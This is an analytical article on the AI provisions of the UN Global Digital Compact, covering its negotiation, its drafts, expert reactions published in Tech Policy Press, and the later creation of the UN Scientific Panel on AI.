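# Tech Policy Press on the AI provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact

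## What did governments agree on AI at the UN in September 2024?

In September 2024, governments at the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In its section on artificial intelligence, they committed to creating an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. About two weeks later, on 8 October, Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that covers technology and democracy, published *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. It collects short responses from seven invited contributors, who work at research and policy institutes, advocacy groups, an asset management firm and the Finnish parliament.

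A photo caption in the article gives 23 September 2024 as the date of adoption, but the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), is dated 22 September. Governments adopted it at a summit that ran over both days, which probably explains the slip.

### The summit and the vote

About 100 heads of state and government came to New York for the Summit of the Future. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's independent account, *Summit of the Future* (2024), traces the idea to a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In 2022 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, decided that leaders would adopt a "Pact for the Future", a broad political declaration. States would negotiate the text and agree it by consensus in advance. The final Pact contains 56 promised actions, on subjects from development finance to reform of the Security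 Council. The Compact is the first of its two annexes, and a Declaration on Future Generations is the second.

Negotiations took about 18 months. Pairs of ambassadors, called co-facilitators, wrote the drafts and collected comments. Sweden and Zambia filled this role for the Compact, according to the United Nations page *About the Pact*. Much of the bargaining was private. In July the co-facilitators tried to finalize the text with a "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected to the Compact under this procedure before the summit, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, an account by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The President of the Assembly released the final drafts only on the eve of the meeting.

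The outcome was still undecided when delegates met on Sunday morning. Guterres had prepared three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the outcome was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, spoke first. In the UN General Assembly's record of its *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), he complained that delegations had never gathered at one table to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph. He asked for more talks. Failing that, he proposed an amendment, also on behalf of Belarus and Nicaragua. The United Nations press release *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* describes added language on avoiding duplicated work and on UN intervention in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". The amendment would also have stressed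 that decisions at the UN belong to governments. A United Nations news report (2024) said it would have played down the role of civil society and the private sector.

The Assembly never voted on the content of the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action, a procedural motion that ends debate on a proposal and drops it. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. It passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against, while China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. Because Sudan voted against the motion and Algeria abstained, ABC News overstates African unity when it credits all 54 African nations with opposing Russia. The 143 votes also don't measure enthusiasm for the text, since Mexico's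 delegate told the Assembly that Mexico, too, would have liked to propose amendments.

The Assembly's President, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, then asked whether he could take it that members wished to adopt the draft. Nobody called for a vote, and the Pact with its annexes became resolution 79/1. At the UN, "adopted by consensus" means only that a text passed without a vote, so a government can let it through and still reject parts of it. Russia did so, announcing that it was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Vershinin had objected in particular to the provisions on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN's human rights office. None of these is about AI as such, though the objection about non-governmental organisations is relevant to every passage of the Compact that gives them a role.

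"Non-binding" refers to the legal force of the text. A treaty creates obligations for the states that ratify it, whereas an Assembly resolution about what governments should do at home is a recommendation they can ignore without breaking any law. Barbora Bukovská of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, who contributed to Hendrix's article, counted the Compact's non-binding status among its weaknesses. But the Assembly controls the UN's own organisation and budget, so its decisions to set up a UN body or give the Secretary-General a task have practical consequences even though the rest of the text is non-binding.

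Vershinin disputed even this, calling the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that" and arguing that new mandates could come only from later negotiations between governments. He had a point about the AI bodies. A Secretariat official told the same meeting that their cost could not be estimated because states had not yet settled the bodies' "modalities", the UN's word for working rules.

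### The AI section, paragraph by paragraph

The fifth of the Compact's five objectives is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". It covers paragraphs 50 to 63 of the UN General Assembly text. Governments have decided something where they "commit" to an act or "request" one from a UN official, but where they "encourage" or "call on" others to act, they depend on those others being willing.

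Paragraphs 50 to 54 state principles but assign no tasks. Governments recognise the need for a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach to governing AI, with full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing ones, and meaningful participation by stakeholders (companies, engineers, academics and civil society) (50). They acknowledge existing national, regional and other efforts, and see an urgent need to assess how AI may affect sustainable development and people's well-being and rights (51). They promise to share AI's benefits and reduce its risks in full respect of international law, including human rights law, taking into account frameworks such as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture (52). They also undertake to govern AI in the public interest, support local languages and locally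 generated data, and address possible harm to jobs and the environment (53). They give the UN an important role in AI governance, which they say should remain adaptable and open to stakeholders (54).

Paragraph 55 lists four aims:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- to make different countries' approaches to governance compatible, by sharing good practice;
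- to help countries, above all developing ones, build the capacity to develop, use and govern AI;
- to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Governments make their substantive decisions in paragraph 56, where they commit to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) within the UN. The Panel will be multidisciplinary and geographically balanced, and will use evidence to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. Governments also commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), involving governments and all relevant stakeholders, "in the margins" of existing UN conferences and meetings.

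Governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue but left open almost everything that would determine their influence: how many experts would sit on the Panel, who would choose them, how often they would report, and whether the Dialogue could produce anything beyond discussion. Under paragraph 57, the President of the Assembly would appoint two more co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out the rules with governments and consult other stakeholders. The Assembly would then adopt the result, which it did in August 2025, eleven months after the summit.

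The wording is weaker from paragraph 58 onwards, where governments call on technical standards organisations to collaborate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Governments say they will promote AI systems that preserve languages and cultures (59). They encourage international partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power (60), promise to use existing UN and other mechanisms to build skills in developing countries (61), and support cooperation on data sets, affordable computing and local solutions (62). Paragraphs 59 to 62 don't specify any funding or say who must deliver these commitments.

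In paragraph 63, governments go a little further. They encourage public and private investment, and they ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building and present them to the Assembly. This request counts as a decision because it is an instruction, but it only calls for options, and no government pledged money.

In paragraph 74, outside the AI section, governments also decide to hold a high-level review of the whole Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

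The Compact does not cover military AI. Paragraph 3 limits its objectives and commitments to "the non-military domain", and this limit also applies to the Panel and the Dialogue. The main text of the Pact addresses military AI separately in Action 27, where governments agree to keep assessing the risks and to leave lethal autonomous weapons to existing talks. The Compact gives no test for telling military from civilian AI. The boundary is much less clear than the wording suggests, because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model.

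In the section, governments do not ban any use of AI, set a threshold for dangerous systems or require anything of the companies that build AI. Their most specific request to developers comes earlier in the Compact, under information integrity, where they ask developers to counter harm from AI-generated content with measures such as labelling and watermarking.

### From the April draft to the September text

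The published drafts show how governments arrived at this wording, but not which governments asked for what. The first, or "zero", draft, which the policy observatory Digital Watch hosts as *Global Digital Compact*, was in circulation by 18 April 2024. That day, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital responded in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), worried that "multistakeholder cooperation" might mean less than "multistakeholder governance". Revisions followed in May, June and July. States objected to the July text under the silence procedure, and another version followed. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, another contributor to Hendrix's article, counted four revisions before adoption.

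The Dialogue changed the most. In April it was an "annual global dialogue" among experts from civil society, universities, engineering, companies and government AI safety institutes, with no mention of holding it alongside other meetings. The May revision (Digital Watch's copy of the *Global Digital Compact*) replaced it with an International Contact Group of government experts, who would meet once a year alongside major UN conferences. The 26 June revision (United Nations, *Global Digital Compact*, 2024) restored the dialogue and put "Annual" in its name, but made it a meeting of member states, with stakeholders supplying "inputs". It also said only that the event "could" take place alongside other meetings.

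Under the adopted text, the Dialogue "will" meet in the margins of another event, and it is no longer guaranteed to meet annually. The text also restores stakeholders as participants alongside governments, after the May and June drafts had removed them, so the change is not entirely a retreat. Meeting in the margins is cheaper for small delegations, who are already in town, but it makes the Dialogue depend on another event's calendar and agenda.

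The second change narrowed the title of the fifth objective from emerging technologies to artificial intelligence. The April title was "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". The list of objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 15 May replaced "govern" with "strengthen international governance" but still covered emerging technologies, as did the June version. By 11 July, the title in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) named only artificial intelligence.

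The narrowing had begun earlier in the body of the text. Between May and June, the proposed panel's subject changed from "AI and Emerging Technologies" to AI alone. This made its remit easier to define, but governments could no longer present the Compact as preparation for whichever technology comes next.

Other commitments also weakened between drafts. The April draft had the panel reporting every six months and the June draft every year, but the final text has no schedule. The April and May drafts instructed the Secretary-General to set up a global fund for AI and emerging technologies, with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025. The June draft kept the fund but dropped the figure, and by September the financing options in paragraph 63 had replaced the fund. A promise to "adhere to" UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics became a promise to take it into account. The description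 of the UN's role changed from "central" in April to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important".

### What became of the Advisory Body's recommendations

While diplomats negotiated the Compact, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was separately working on the same questions. Guterres had formed it in October 2023 with 39 experts from 33 countries. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. The Advisory Body's main complaint was about representation. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. The United Nations' release on the Advisory Body's *Proposals* (2024) also stressed this finding.

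The report makes seven recommendations. Set beside the Compact, they fared as follows.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | Nearest provision in the Compact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | The Panel, with no reporting schedule (56) | Taken up, details deferred |
| 2. Policy dialogue twice a year, on the margins of UN meetings | The Dialogue, in the margins, with no frequency (56) | Taken up, but weakened |
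| 3. AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards | A call on standards organisations to collaborate (58) | Weakened |
| 4. Network of UN-affiliated centres offering expertise, computing power and training data | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing mechanisms (60 to 62) | Weakened |
| 5. Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options (63) | Weakened and deferred |
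| 6. Global framework for AI training data | None in the AI section; a working group on data governance in general (48) | Dropped as an AI measure |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office for all digital technologies (72) | Replaced by something broader |

The overlap between the Compact and the Advisory Body's final report is not much evidence that one influenced the other. The Compact's April draft already included a panel, a dialogue and a fund, five months before the final report came out, although the Advisory Body had published an interim report in December 2023. Both texts grew out of the same discussion around the Secretary-General's office. The clearest direct link is paragraph 63 of the Compact, in which governments ask that the financing options take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund.

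As the second row shows, the experts had themselves suggested the "in the margins" arrangement as a starting point. Governments declined the rest of the design, which called for two meetings a year, one weighted towards opportunities and the other towards risks, at which states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.

Rows six and seven are open to argument. The Advisory Body wanted common standards for where AI training data comes from and how developers use it, along with trusts and marketplaces for exchanging such data. A working group on data governance might address those subjects but is not required to. The office is closer to the Advisory Body's original idea, which was a small unit reporting to the Secretary-General that would support the new panel and dialogue. Governments asked for a plan to build on the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology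 envoy, with AI as one subject among many.

Governments agreed most readily to the two proposals for producing knowledge and holding discussions. They only encouraged the proposals that would have moved money, computing power or data between countries, or left them to the Secretary-General for further work. This matters for the 118 countries outside the earlier initiatives, because a seat in a dialogue addresses the complaint about representation but doesn't provide computing clusters to countries that have none.

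Guterres told the summit that governments had reached the first "truly universal agreement" on AI governance, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. That description was generous, since the UN's own High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence lists two General Assembly resolutions on AI from earlier in 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. The Compact was new in promising standing institutions, though modest ones. Even the Advisory Body did not propose an international AI agency, but it warned that states might need bodies with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more acute. The Compact does not provide for such bodies, and governments' first scheduled opportunity to reconsider it as a whole is the review that paragraph 74 sets for the General Assembly session opening in September 2027.

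## What did the Tech Policy Press contributors make of the Compact?

The seven people Hendrix invited to respond agreed about many of the Compact's faults but were more divided over whether a broad, voluntary text could change anything. Most wrote only a few paragraphs, but several, or their organisations, also published longer statements that clarify their positions.

### Equity and money

Alison Gillwald, executive director of the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, thought negotiators had significantly eroded the principles of equity and redress, along with commitments to "international solidarity funding beyond AI". She still thought it "perhaps a triumph" that such divided governments had agreed on anything, and she called the flawed Compact the only hope of organising a global response to digital inequality. Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation* opens with the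 same judgment, then discusses how African countries could use the Compact's mechanisms.

Gillwald's main objection was to the "tech solutionism" she saw in both the Compact and the Advisory Body's report, the belief that technology can fix problems with social causes. A new internet connection closes the gap between people online and people offline, but not the gap between people with the money and skills to profit from the internet and people who are barely online. People who do little online also contribute little to the large data sets behind AI systems, so those systems represent them badly or discriminate against them. Gillwald argued that frameworks for "responsible and ethical" AI cannot correct this. Her reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a rule about handling data carefully does not add the people who are missing from it.

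The text only partly supports her. In the Compact itself, the United Nations' *Annex I*, governments state that fair inclusion requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" and acknowledge that gaps in data can bias results. So they recognise structural inequality but commit to little that would reduce it. For example, they promise technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owner free to refuse.

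Governments had replaced the proposed AI fund with a request for voluntary financing options, though Gillwald's phrase "beyond AI" might also suggest that the money for AI survived. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Global digital governance after the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) makes a similar mistake when it describes the Compact as a call to set up a global AI fund. But the German foundation is right on its larger point that the UN's efforts will be credible only if countries on the sidelines of AI get tangible benefits from them.

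Gillwald's colleague Scott Timcke had already made a related case about the Advisory Body's report in Tech Policy Press on 26 September. *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (Timcke, 2024) starts from a dilemma that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and G. A. Cohen discuss. Some sacrifices are so small that the rich cannot reasonably refuse them, and others are so large that the poor cannot reasonably demand them. A fair agreement is possible if these two levels are close, but in a very unequal world they may be far apart.

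Timcke thought the Advisory Body had avoided this problem. Its members gave less prominence to the concentration of power in the AI sector than in their first draft, and they set weapons aside, which he called a significant error. He also wanted more attention to the physical side of AI, such as where data centres are, whose laws apply to them and who controls them. His complaint that nobody made a concerted effort to direct investment to the Global South fits the Compact better than the report, which, as he notes, recommends a global fund.

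### A broad text and a closed process

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was the harshest of the seven. He called the text weak and vague on human rights, internet governance and connectivity. He wrote that governments had tried "to do too much too fast" and had started negotiations almost from scratch instead of building on WSIS, the UN summit process of 2003 and 2005 that shaped internet governance. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, also found the text broad but was more forgiving. She argued that it had to be broad for every member state to accept it, and that the details would come only when governments, industry and civil society put it into practice.

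If Komaitis is right, a better process would have produced a stronger text, but if MacKinnon is right, any text that needed everyone's consent would have come out much the same. The drafts grew successively weaker, which supports MacKinnon's view. So does the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026), which attributes the increasingly vague wording to the search for consensus. Komaitis could still answer that governments might have agreed to treat subjects in more depth if they had covered fewer of them.

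ARTICLE 19's *Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, a joint statement by civil society groups, explains more precisely what "weak on human rights" means. Komaitis signed it in a personal capacity, and Barbora Bukovská's organisation, ARTICLE 19, also signed. The signatories point out that governments promise only to "refrain from" internet shutdowns, although they had condemned them in earlier UN resolutions. On surveillance and encryption, governments ask only for compliance with international law. The most important omission the signatories list for AI is a commitment to stop using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, which the General Assembly had included in a recent resolution. The signatories welcomed the Compact's adoption but feared that people would misread the softer wording as lowering existing standards.

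Komaitis was also less negative in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024), an essay he published a week before Hendrix's article. He called the section on human rights "significant progress" and objected mostly to the timing, because governments were due to review WSIS in 2025 anyway, and to how officials ran the consultations. Groups outside government had two minutes each to speak before officials cut them off, and the co-facilitators once closed a session while people were still waiting for their turn. He expected more of this if digital policy moved to UN headquarters in New York, where civil society has less access than in Geneva.

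Other participants outside government also complained about the process, but some liked the result better. In CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates*, Byron Holland, head of the Canadian internet registry CIRA, concluded that the technical community "can live with it". Governments had affirmed that internet governance must remain multi-stakeholder, with engineers, companies and civil society taking part, and had recognised the technical community, which the April draft left out. Holland worried mainly about a planned UN coordination office and the phrase "enhanced cooperation", which some countries have used to argue for more government control.

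Komaitis shared the worry about the office. In Hendrix's article, he warned that the Compact's new "processes and organs", whose purpose nobody yet knew, would move the debate deeper into the UN. In his own essay, he also predicted that the office would not be accountable to member states. That seems wrong, since governments asked the Secretary-General to consult them and bring a proposal to the Assembly, where they could reject it. Groups without a vote in the Assembly had more reason to worry than governments did.

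He also saw China's influence in the positions it shared with the G-77, a coalition of 134 developing countries, though he conceded that the Compact did not adopt China's state-led model. Developing countries may have had their own reasons for preferring the UN. As the Heinrich Böll Stiftung observed, many parts of the world had no share in the original vision of internet governance.

Komaitis's argument is weaker for AI than for the internet. The internet already had the Internet Governance Forum, an open yearly meeting under the UN that new bodies might displace. But most countries had taken no part in any of the AI initiatives that the Advisory Body examined, so moving the subject into the UN included many more governments, whatever its effect on everyone else.

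MacKinnon's example of unfinished business was digital public goods, which the Compact defines as open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content. Governments promise to develop and maintain most of these by 2030, so the Compact also makes a commitment on AI outside its AI section. MacKinnon wanted the term to cover community-run projects such as Wikipedia, and feared that governments would favour services under state or corporate control. Her employer has an obvious interest here, but her worry is reasonable because the definition doesn't restrict who runs a project. The definition does require that digital public goods "do no harm", which is hard to assess for an open AI model because anyone can modify it after its release.

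### Can a voluntary text have force?

Bukovská welcomed the Compact as a chance for governments to reaffirm human rights online and to connect more people. But she warned that it might duplicate existing UN work, and she called for clear plans on difficult subjects, such as how to tackle disinformation without restricting free expression. She also thought the Compact might do little to make countries or companies keep to its principles, because it is non-binding.

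Lauren Compere of Boston Common Asset Management, an investment firm, described a way around this. Investors can press companies to follow an international framework whether or not the law requires it. Once the framework becomes a norm, many investors can make the same requests, and a company can no longer dismiss each one as eccentric. Compere's firm helps lead a coalition on ethical AI organised by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental performance. She reported that 50 investors had engaged 75 companies on matters such as risk assessment and remedies for people whom AI systems harm.

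She cited three frameworks as proof that this works, but they differ from the Compact in important ways:

- The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty. It obliges its members to submit climate plans and report on them, and it contains a temperature goal from which investors can work out what to ask of a company.
- The Global Biodiversity Framework is not itself binding, but governments adopted it under a treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it has numbered targets.
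- The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are voluntary, which makes them the closest precedent. They give companies a definite procedure, human rights due diligence, in which a company identifies the harm it may cause, acts to prevent it and reports on what it did.

The Guiding Principles show that a voluntary text can become a standard for investors. They also leave the Compact with less to add, because in it governments ask companies to apply those same principles. Compere acknowledged that much of the Compact "mirrors and re-enforces" what investors already wanted. She added that its effect would depend on how governments took it up, a position close to Bukovská's. Her method is also limited for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had no publicly traded shares in 2024, so an ordinary fund manager had little leverage over them.

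Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance gave an example of a voluntary promise that helps a company resist a government. If officials order a network operator to cut off millions of people, the operator can now point to governments' own pledge to refrain from shutdowns.

### What governments asked of companies

Rydzak found ten "soft commandments" for technology companies among more than a hundred commitments by states. The table lists them in his order and shows whom the Compact's text addresses in each.

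| Request | Addressees |
|---|---|
| Apply the UN Guiding Principles | The private sector |
| Respect human rights and carry out due diligence | Technology companies and developers |
| Prevent abuse online and provide remedies | Technology companies, developers and social media platforms |
| Take account of users of all backgrounds | Technology companies and developers |
| Co-develop accountability frameworks for the industry | Technology companies and developers |
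| Provide safety materials and safeguards, especially for children | Technology companies and social media platforms |
| Set up ways to report violations | Social media platforms |
| Make systems more transparent and accountable | Technology companies and social media platforms |
| Give researchers access to data | Social media platforms |
| Counter harm from AI-enabled content | Technology companies and developers |

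He considered most of these laudable and liked them best where they were precise. The request for transparency, for instance, specifies terms of service, content moderation and informed consent.

Governments ask less of AI developers than the list suggests. Rydzak summarised the last of the ten requests as countering "the risks and harms of AI", but the United Nations text covers only harm from AI-enabled content, such as hate speech, and calls on companies to "continue" work they have presumably begun. Governments ask social media platforms to share data with researchers, but they don't ask AI developers to open their models to outside study. A developer could meet all ten requests without disclosing how it tests a model for dangerous abilities.

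Rydzak and Compere both objected to the request that companies "co-develop industry accountability frameworks". Rydzak read it as asking the industry to regulate itself, despite its poor record and little incentive to do it well. Compere thought governments and civil society should lead instead of the companies. Neither mentioned that the companies are also supposed to consult governments and others and commit to "auditable public reports". Their objection still holds, because a company can consult critics and still write the rules itself.

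Rydzak's own organisation, the World Benchmarking Alliance, had been warmer about the idea in May. Its *Position Paper on Global Digital Compact* (2024) called an earlier version of the clause "a promising step". Governments then strengthened the clause slightly, adding themselves to the parties that companies should consult and asking for more transparency, so the change in wording can't explain the cooler judgment in October. Perhaps the organisation was encouraging negotiators to keep a useful clause in May, and by October Rydzak was free to criticise the result.

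### Which companies endorsed the Compact

Governments also invited companies and other organisations to endorse the Compact, and asked the Secretary-General to make the endorsements public from December 2024. Endorsing commits a company to very little. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, explained in its *Global Digital Compact News Update* (2024) that an endorser supports the vision and principles, chooses which objectives to back and describes relevant activities, but doesn't have to support carrying out every commitment. The Society itself declined to endorse. It said in its *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Endorsement Decision* (2025) that the UN had "decoupled" endorsement from implementation, and that the Society preferred to work on implementation.

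An early United Nations list contains roughly 400 endorsers of the Compact, from 93 countries as of 31 December 2024. Many are small consultancies, charities and youth groups. The larger technology companies on the list include the chip designer Arm, the IT services firm NTT Data and the security company Kaspersky. The International Chamber of Commerce and the US Council for International Business also signed, though a trade body's signature does not commit its members. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are absent. Among the contributors' employers, Research ICT Africa, the Wikimedia Foundation and the World Benchmarking Alliance endorsed the Compact, while ARTICLE 19, the Atlantic Council and Boston Common are not on the list.

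The total later grew to more than 600 endorsements, according to *The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, a set of slides on 2024 and 2025 from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), formerly the technology envoy's office. The UN had aimed for 1,000 by the end of 2025, according to its *Follow-up and review action 3*. That target counts the organisations that sign and doesn't measure whether companies change anything afterwards.

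Governments had also invited companies to consider pledging money. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund that supports work on the Compact, had 8.6 million dollars in commitments by March 2026. The listed donors are governments and philanthropic organisations, not technology companies. Most of the commitments predate the Compact, and companies may have given money elsewhere, so the list is weak evidence about corporate generosity. But the dates do suggest that the Compact brought this fund little new money.

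Compere's method works without endorsements because an investor can judge a company against the Compact even if the company never signed it. But an endorsement would have let the investor quote the company's own words, and the early list of endorsers includes none of the largest AI companies.

### Whose views the article collects

Hendrix asked for reactions to the whole Compact, so most contributors wrote about digital policy in general. AI comes up in Gillwald's remarks on data, in one of Rydzak's ten requests and in Compere's account of her work with investors. Komaitis's "organs" presumably include the Panel and the Dialogue, but he discusses neither, and none of the seven contributors names the Dialogue. The outlet had already approached the summit through internet governance in June, when Hendrix (2024) interviewed Atlantic Council experts for *Internet Governance Is At A Crossroads*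 about competing American and Chinese visions of the internet.

Hendrix included no AI developers or technical AI researchers. An engineer could have said how well the watermarks that governments recommend survive editing, and someone from a leading AI company could have explained whether the ten requests would change anything the company did. Hendrix also included nobody from a G-77 government to answer Komaitis, and Gillwald's institute was the only organisation from the Global South.

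The contributors were also less independent of one another than their job titles suggest. Rydzak and Compere, who made the same objection to self-regulation, work together through the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition. Komaitis and Bukovská's organisation had signed the same joint statement. Their agreement on these points is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

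Only Timo Harakka, a member of the Finnish parliament, discussed the Panel at length. He hoped it would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had done for climate science. He was a committed supporter who had signed a declaration by AI experts on the principles the Panel should follow. He was writing in October 2024, before the Panel existed, so he had no track record to judge.

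## Has the Scientific Panel become the authority its supporters wanted?

In Hendrix's article, Timo Harakka hoped the Panel would be a body "modeled after the IPCC" that would assess AI's progress, give politicians "real risk probabilities" and advise them on policy. He also wanted a "credible global authority" to curb both overly optimistic and dystopian claims. By late 2026 the Panel had published one report and one brief, and no government had the right to edit either. But the report put no probability on the gravest risks it covered, and its policy advice was scattered and cautious. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had voted against appointing the Panel's members.

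### The declaration Harakka signed

Harakka wrote that AI experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study had agreed on "core principles of the Panel" in a "Manhattan Declaration". That was an overstatement, because Bengio, Nelson and colleagues (2024) never mention a panel in *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. They set out ten principles for AI research and its use, such as cooperation across borders, open methods and the inclusion of researchers from everywhere. They offer to help the UN and others govern AI on the basis of evidence, but they don't discuss who would choose the experts on a UN body, fund it or approve its conclusions, which became the contested points.

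Twenty-one people signed it on 22 September 2024, after a meeting at UN headquarters, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. They included both co-chairs of the Advisory Body and senior people from Alphabet and IBM. Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, a professor in Madras, later joined the Panel. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, seems to have joined too, since the Panel has a Chinese member of that name. In their last principle, the signatories promise to consider long-term risks "while not discounting the current day and near-term risks and harms". Critics later accused the Panel of getting that balance wrong.

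### How governments built the Panel

Governments had promised a panel in the Compact but left its rules to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led. According to Rahimi-Midani (2025) in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, the talks took eight months, and civil society, academics and industry were invited only twice, for a couple of hours each time. Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Rahimi-Midani wrote that others quietly agreed, without naming them. According to the UN's summary of a debate, the European Union's delegate said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first.

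The result was a compromise, resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to government nominees. The Assembly then appoints them. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest with their nomination, and members must keep doing so.

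The Panel's main job is to produce an annual report that draws together existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also issue shorter thematic briefs. It cannot cover military AI, a limit that governments tightened during negotiations. The June 2025 UN General Assembly draft stated only that the resolution focused on non-military AI, while the July draft extended the limit to all of the Panel's work. Governments provided no new budget, so the Panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which is why critics can ask about its donors.

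Rahimi-Midani feared that the nationality cap would keep out some of the best experts. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, so Americans and Chinese together hold four of the 40 seats, although companies in their countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The cap probably deprived the Panel of some expertise, but without it, those two countries could easily have appeared to dominate a panel meant to serve 193 states.

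The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres proposed 40 of them on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the Assembly took up the list eight days later. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote the previous August, but this time it asked for a vote. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

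The UN recorded 117 votes in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic, a newspaper in Indiana. The opposition was tiny, but the United States has more power than any other government over the companies whose products the Panel assesses.

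Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging that the nominee's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, created a conflict of interest. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name and keep the rest. Governments could therefore veto the full list, but they lacked the control over individual choices that Iran seems to have wanted.

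### How the Panel differs from the IPCC

| Question | IPCC | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | A bureau that member governments elect picks authors, mostly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text? | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The Panel alone |
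| How long does a report take? | The sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 | About three months for the first report, then one report a year |
| Can it prescribe policy? | No | No |

Harakka's model was the IPCC, which doesn't prescribe policy, so in asking for "policy advice" he may have wanted more than the IPCC provides.

The Panel differs most from the IPCC in who approves the text. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", because it lets governments weaken what scientists write. The Panel avoids that problem, but governments can more easily disown its report because they haven't approved any of it. The Panel's design favours scientists' needs over those of governments. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the G-77, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations'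 *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

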